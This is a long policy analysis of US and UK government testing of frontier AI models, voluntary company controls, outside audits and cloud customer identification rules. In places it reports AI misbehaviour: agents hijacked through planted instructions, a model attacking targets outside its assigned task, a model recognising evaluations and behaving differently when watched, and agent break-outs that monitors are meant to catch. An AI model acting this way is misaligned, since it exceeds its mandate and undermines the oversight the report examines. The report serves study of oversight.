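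Some of the tests are exams, such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a company that makes training data and benchmarks, worked on it with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

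A high score on such an exam doesn't show what evaluators call uplift, the extra help the model would give a would-be poisoner, who might find the same answers in a textbook. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment in which some novices work with the model and others without it, but this is slow and expensive. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI invited public comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

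Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need a different kind of test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way, so someone has to examine every step.

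The evaluators then give the developer their findings. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model, delay the release or go ahead unchanged. In July 2025 CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The staff could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws only after its release.

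### CAISI's agreements

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that the center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

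On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It is unclear from this total how many evaluations took place before a release or led a developer to change anything. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Classified work is useful because a realistic test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, for example, may require questions that CAISI can't show to a company's ordinary staff.

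CAISI is small and has had a lot of turnover. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that the administration had ordered this amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and pointed to its work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI had found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times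 as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they came across. That finding could help companies choose a model and seems unlikely to help an attacker much. By November CAISI had not resumed publishing its findings, although it has since published the draft guidance on uplift.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration also recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be true, but because CAISI does not currently publish its findings, outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had been softened.

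### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were competing over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The intelligence agencies largely won, since section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Commerce, which houses CAISI, is one of several offices they must consult.

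Under section 3(a), these agencies build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Liu reads the rules as having one official both set the standard and apply it, and objects that nobody outside would be there to catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and take no money from AI developers, to add a second opinion while preserving secrecy. But several of these centers work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the official they were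 checking. An extra assessor would also take up some of a short testing period.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a developer can decline the program but "can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right, because the NSA can test any model it can buy or download. The label itself imposes no duty, and it might even help sales, because section 2 of the order tells CISA to make it easier for agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities to get covered models for cyber defense. The main risk for a developer is that officials considering stronger measures, such as an export license, would probably start with the labeled models.

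Under Section 3(b), a developer can voluntarily ask whether its model is covered and give the government up to 30 days' access to it, under rules on confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could get it as early as September 1, 61 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered three days would be within the terms of the order.

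The early release to partners is meant to give defenders, such as banks and power companies, time to repair their systems before attackers can use a model that is good at finding software flaws. Early access is also commercially valuable, but the order contains no criteria for choosing who gets it, so a company left out would have no standard to cite in a complaint. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

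The window was apparently longer in an earlier draft. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade website, says the original text required a 90-day review and that developers reportedly pushed for 14 days. It also relays reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied the president before he pulled the order. The White House has not confirmed any of this. Nextgov/FCW described the testing in the May draft as voluntary, so the two accounts may concern different versions. If the 90 days ran up to public release, the cut was smaller than it looks for developers that give partners access long before the public. In the example above, the government's lead over the public would have fallen from 90 days to 61.

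### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

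Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but with no clear definition of either. This description could be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, or just a loose summary of the classified threshold.

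The rules for handling models are more concrete. Officials would keep the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log who did. These precautions matter because each additional copy of a model's weights gives spies another chance to steal them. Several offices would share the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model are more informative, because further training can change what a model does. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has less time to fix it, and more money and publicity at stake if it delays.

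The framework excludes open-weight models. The administration wants American open models used around the world, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and a review could slow them down. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. If evaluators find a danger in a closed model after release, the developer can change it or switch it off. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the last chance to act on a test result is before release.

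The White House has given no public reason for keeping the framework secret. The order classifies the cyber benchmark, but it doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework or forbid them from doing so. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials could reasonably hide where they store models and how they guard them, but that wouldn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model from the companies that weren't invited, or the criteria for trusted partners from everyone who might want to become one.

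The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that it has done so since. Officials met the Accord's signatories on December 3, and the dates they announced concerned the companies' own controls and audits.

It is less clear whether the framework is in use. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks didn't establish that any company had supplied a model through the program. The government had already seen models early by then. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave it early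 access to a cyber model the same month. Both cases came before the framework was finished, so later reviews could rest on the framework, CAISI's agreements or informal requests.

### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with developers, and it has published more of its results. In one of its cyber tests, an agent tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. In March 2026 the institute's researchers compared models on this test, allowing 10 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

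In April the institute reported its results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. With a larger allowance of tokens, Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps and completed all of them in three of its ten attempts. No earlier model had done so even once. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agent wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded company. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

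The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, this time to see what the model did without being asked. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that the victims rely on. The rate might be much lower with the filters on, but the comparison is still worrying because the more capable model exceeded its instructions more often.

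The institute may get fewer chances to run such tests before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had received it.

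The request would delay British testing without banning it. But if the American review lasts until launch day, the institute can't test the model before release. The public would lose more from this than the US government would, because CAISI no longer publishes its own results.

### The limits of testing before release

Evaluators rarely have enough time. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, an evaluator with time for 50 runs has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300 runs, and someone may have to read long records of many of them. Thirty days is enough for a set of automated exams but short for an uplift experiment, in which evaluators have to recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and watch them work for weeks.

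A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13 percent of the test conversations that someone might be testing it, and it probably recognized other tests without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but models may get better at recognizing tests as developers train them on increasingly varied tasks.

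Even a model that isn't hiding its abilities can look weaker than it is if evaluators fail to draw them out, a problem called weak elicitation. Evaluators have to find good prompts, give the model suitable tools and let it work for long enough. When the British researchers raised the allowance in their network test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with more money and patience than the evaluators could therefore get more out of the same model. This makes a test much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

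Testing at release also covers only part of a model's life. It comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. A model that passed can also become more dangerous later, if the developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. CAISI's agreements address this later risk by allowing evaluations after release.

There is also no agreed consequence for a bad result. Executive Order 14409 sets a threshold for which models it covers but not for which can be released, and section 3(c) disclaims any licensing power. If the NSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, officials would have to persuade the company or use another law, as they did in June when they put Anthropic under a license order.

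One advantage of evaluators being unable to block a release is that a developer has less to lose by giving them a version without safeguards and telling them where it is weak. If a failed test automatically stopped the release, the developer would have a reason to supply a worse-performing version, and evaluators would have to verify that they had received the real one. A reasonable compromise would be to agree in advance on what happens after particular findings. For example, the developer could promise to release a model first to trusted partners if it completes the 32-step attack. The developer would keep control of the release but would have a harder time explaining away a bad result.

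### Pressure to take part

A voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice if companies need it to win government contracts. In May 2026 the administration was discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The order Trump signed a month later does not make testing a condition of selling to government, and no such condition has appeared in the published accounts of the framework.

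The government is also eager to buy frontier models, which weakens its bargaining position. In June the White House told defense and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Defense One reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Meanwhile the NSA kept using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, except for a temporary interruption in parts of the agency during the separate dispute over export controls. The Pentagon dispute was about military use rather than government testing, but it suggests that a leading developer can refuse a demand from the Pentagon and keep some of the government's business.

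The export controls probably put more pressure on developers than the contracts do. The June license order effectively took Anthropic's two newest models off the market until the company had worked with the government to strengthen their security. Any developer of a similar model now has a good reason to offer early access, even if it sells nothing to the government. Testing is therefore already less voluntary for the few companies at the frontier than the order suggests. Developers of less advanced models face little pressure to take part and may not be able to. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave those models out.

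## Voluntary company controls and outside audits

A government that can't order companies to act can still negotiate voluntary commitments. Officials can offer good publicity and a reason to put off legislation, and they can hint at what they might do if companies refuse. Companies also benefit if their rivals accept the same burdens. The six companies signed the Accord while the FTC was investigating the industry, soon after developers had disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

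Finding out whether companies keep such promises is much harder. The best evidence comes from the commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023.

### The 2023 commitments and their scores

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, followed by eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments are to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

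The July text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. Read literally, it exempted every new model from a company that stayed just behind the leader. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so the commitments didn't end with Biden's term. But after Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the 16 signatories would say explicitly that they still stood by them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

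The White House had set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies from outside, using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A company got a point on a question only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised; leaks and press reports didn't count.

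The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple did worst, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored highest on labeling audio and images, averaging 92 percent. Companies that made no such models got the points automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero on weight protection, and only Anthropic disclosed a program for catching insider threats. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public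 information with the government.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights very well but keep quiet about it for good security reasons. The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them before discussion, while two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

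Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments do three things that the Accord, as signed, did not: specify what counts as completion, suit each company's business, and allow the public to verify them, for example through a progress report after six months.

### The Accord's four layers

All but one of the one-page Accord's six corporate signatories, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other five had scores ranging from 50 percent for Nvidia to 83 percent for OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits".

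Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise covers training as well as deployment, whereas the 2023 red-teaming commitment covered only major public releases. This is an improvement because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test.

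After the meeting of December 3, Reuters reported that the companies would announce a process for these controls by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The written standard, including which alarms require staff to stop a run, and the results of drills would be much better evidence that the controls work than an announcement. In a drill, engineers could hide 200 simulated break-outs among ordinary agent runs and count how many the monitors flagged. If the monitors flagged 190, the company would know that they miss about 5 percent of the kinds of break-out it thought to simulate. An outsider could repeat the exercise.

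By December 31, each company is to have an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. Many developers already have safety teams (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), so a company could meet this deadline by renaming one. The team would be more convincing if it reported to someone other than the executive in charge of launches and kept a log of each fault, with the date it was fixed or the name of whoever decided to leave it unfixed.

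The team's members also have to be able to deliver bad news safely. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information with outside safety researchers, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi worries that the dismissals could have a chilling effect on their former colleagues, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

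Companies also have until December 31 to hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. A signed contract would meet the deadline, and the milestones set no date for a first report. To show that the audit was serious, a company would have to publish the contract's terms on scope, fees and access, and then the findings, but the Accord requires only that auditors report to the board committee.

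An independent committee of directors is to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems they uncover. Companies only aim to have the committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. Minutes would confirm that it met, but decisions that cost the company money would be evidence that it affected what the company did.

OpenAI already has such a committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group, which otherwise doubts the independence of OpenAI's oversight, adds that little is known about when or why the committee did so. A committee like this is weaker where one person can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who blocked a release he wanted could lose their seats.

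A company could therefore meet every deadline by writing a document, forming a team, signing a contract and holding a meeting, and nobody outside the company would know whether its controls work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is responsible for following up on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

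Trump instructed the Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Force therefore promotes the industry as well as overseeing it. The 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. The Force could use the report to tell the public which companies met those deadlines, though no such requirement appears in the published accounts. The Force has also commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

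Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the Force is to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. According to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such an organization, which can fine or expel them because federal law requires most brokers to belong and a federal agency supervises it. Without a statute, an AI version could write standards but would have trouble imposing them on a company that preferred to leave.

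### The dispute over self-policing

Supporters of the Accord can point to its speed. The companies went from signing to dated milestones in just over nine weeks, while BIS spent more than a year on its reporting rule and never finished it. Companies can also revise voluntary controls as models change, without waiting for a new rule. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told AP that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

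Supporters also think companies are more likely to keep promises they make publicly. Investors, customers and employees can all press a company to keep its promise, and the FTC can treat a broken one as deception. Zuckerberg wrote that the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology.

Critics say the Accord is too vague for this to work. It contains no technical standards, no test of an auditor's independence, no duty to publish findings and no penalties. Robin Jia, also at the University of Southern California, doubts that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

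The critics have the stronger case for now. If a company promises "robust" controls and then suffers a breach, it can reply that the controls were robust by its own definition, and the FTC would struggle to prove otherwise. The 2023 scores also support the critics, because companies could easily show that they had done what suited their business but showed little about the security of their weights. The minimum standards due in January could change this if companies publish them, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise, but for the same reason a company's lawyers may want the standards to promise as little as possible.

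Competition law could also make companies wary of agreeing on the detailed common standards that the Accord lacks. The signatories agreed to meet and set standards together, but Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. State law may eventually fill some of the gap. California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in the autumn of 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

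### What an auditor needs

Financial auditing is the obvious model for outside audits of AI developers. A listed American company prepares its accounts under common accounting rules, and an outside firm inspects its records and gives a public opinion on whether the accounts follow them. If managers withhold records, the firm can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, which alarms investors.

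In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, so being paid by a developer doesn't by itself disqualify an AI evaluator. Other business between the evaluator and the developer is a bigger worry. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

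AI auditors have no shared standards comparable to accounting rules. Accounting rules specify the year in which a company should record its revenue, for example, but there is no agreement on how many simulated escape attempts by an AI model a monitor must catch. Until there is, auditors can only check a company against its own standards. This is still useful because companies do depart from their written procedures, but a company with low standards would pass easily.

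An auditor also needs time and access. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'. METR thinks outside evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

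The freedom to publish matters as much. On November 5, METR released a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays the main finding, that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't see, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those are fair reasons to withhold them from the public, but they would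 be poor reasons to withhold them from an AI regulator, which the United States does not have.

### How far the embedded evaluators have got

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard and by the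 one Congress adopted after Enron.

By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also have a legal right to see the records, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. McCandlish said the November report was separate from this program, so it isn't evidence of how the program works.

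OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
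| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms vary a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid project starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's board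 committee gets the full report. These are sensible protections for a first attempt, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors in the four projects can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two seem able to talk to employees, who could tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

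OpenAI also says that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They do so only in part, because the Accord calls for an outside judgment on whether a company's controls and monitoring work, and Apollo's question about detection covers only some of that. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, would come closest to providing that judgment, but METR and OpenAI had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI made the announcement. thezvi objects that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

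Transluce should finish its six weeks in mid-January, and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March. OpenAI's directors will therefore have little of this work to consider if they review the company's compliance by January 31.

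## Identifying the customers of cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so a government can also learn about a training run from the company that owns the chips. An infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved, for how long and at what price, but it may not know who the customer really is.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

American export controls apply when someone ships a controlled chip to another country or transfers it within one. Cloud customers use chips over the internet without moving them, so BIS doesn't consider cloud computing an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes how, as a result, data centers in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East rent advanced chips to customers in places like China,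 where shipping the same chips would require a license.

Governments can also control rented compute more easily than sold chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip that has been sold is hard to get back. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that providers identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, keep records on them and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would move as the frontier advanced, so that the scheme would not affect most customers.

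The US government started from a different worry, that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities (section 1) and let it restrict the accounts of particular countries or people (section 2). Biden added AI in Executive Order 14110, which told Commerce to require providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. He relied partly on the national emergency that Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015, which Trump had also used (White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023).

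Commerce combined the two orders in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024. The rule would require cloud providers to check the identities of far more customers than Egan and Heim suggested.

### Who would have to check customers

The proposal covers any US person that offers processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose, even as a free trial. BIS thought the definition also covered proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. A company that only lets customers query its own model would probably not be covered, because those customers can't run software they choose on its machines.

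American resellers also count as providers, though they can adopt their supplier's procedures instead of writing their own. BIS refused to exempt small firms because it expected hackers to use them, but it excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A subsidiary that resells its parent's computing would still have duties as a foreign reseller, but one that owns a data center abroad might not be covered at all.

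### The customer identification program

Each provider would need a customer identification program, a written procedure for establishing who its customers are. The provider would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If the customer and its beneficial owners are all US persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply to the account.

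For foreign customers and owners, the provider has to collect:

- the full legal or business name
- the address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times

The provider must then verify the identities before it opens the account. It can use documents, other methods or both, as long as it forms a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS left out national identity numbers after earlier commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The provider must keep its records for two years after the customer last uses the account or closes it.

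The proposed rule is unclear about how providers should treat customers who can't prove their identity. It requires verification before an account opens, but it also requires providers to set terms for customers who use an account while verification continues. A final rule would have to settle this, because a hacker may need the account for only a few days.

A provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. It would describe how it detects hacking and large training runs, list its foreign resellers, and say how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify and when it would close them. If Commerce asked for a copy of the program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. Commerce could also point out shortcomings and request an audit.

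### Resellers, exemptions and special measures

Commerce can't easily regulate a reseller in another country, so the proposal works through the American supplier. The supplier must ensure that each foreign reseller runs an identification program that meets the same standard, and must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller hasn't fixed a problem. The preamble defines a foreign reseller as one with an account at an American provider. If that reseller rents to a second reseller, which rents to the final customer, the second reseller may have no duties.

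Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification rules if they run a program to detect and stop abuse. The program would have to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, and specify how staff will respond. A board or senior manager would have to approve it. The commerce secretary would consult four other departments or agencies before deciding, and would count cooperation with police and data sharing with other providers in a provider's favor. Exempt providers would still have to report foreign training runs.

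The "special measures" come from section 2 of Trump's order. If many people in a country use American cloud services for hacking, or resell them to hackers, Commerce could ban or restrict accounts for customers there. It could do the same to a particular foreign person who repeatedly does either. A measure would last up to a year unless Commerce extended it, but providers would not have to act on it for 180 days. That delay makes it far too slow against a hacker who changes servers every week. A measure might work against a reseller with an established business, or as a threat to a government that tolerates hacking.

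### Reports of foreign training runs

A provider would have to report when it knew that a foreign person's transaction could result in a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would include awareness that this was highly probable, and a provider couldn't protect itself by avoiding the facts. The duty would apply to customers from any foreign country, so it would cover a British university as well as a Chinese company.

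BIS gave examples of reportable transactions. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, a training job looks too small to report at first but grows after it starts.

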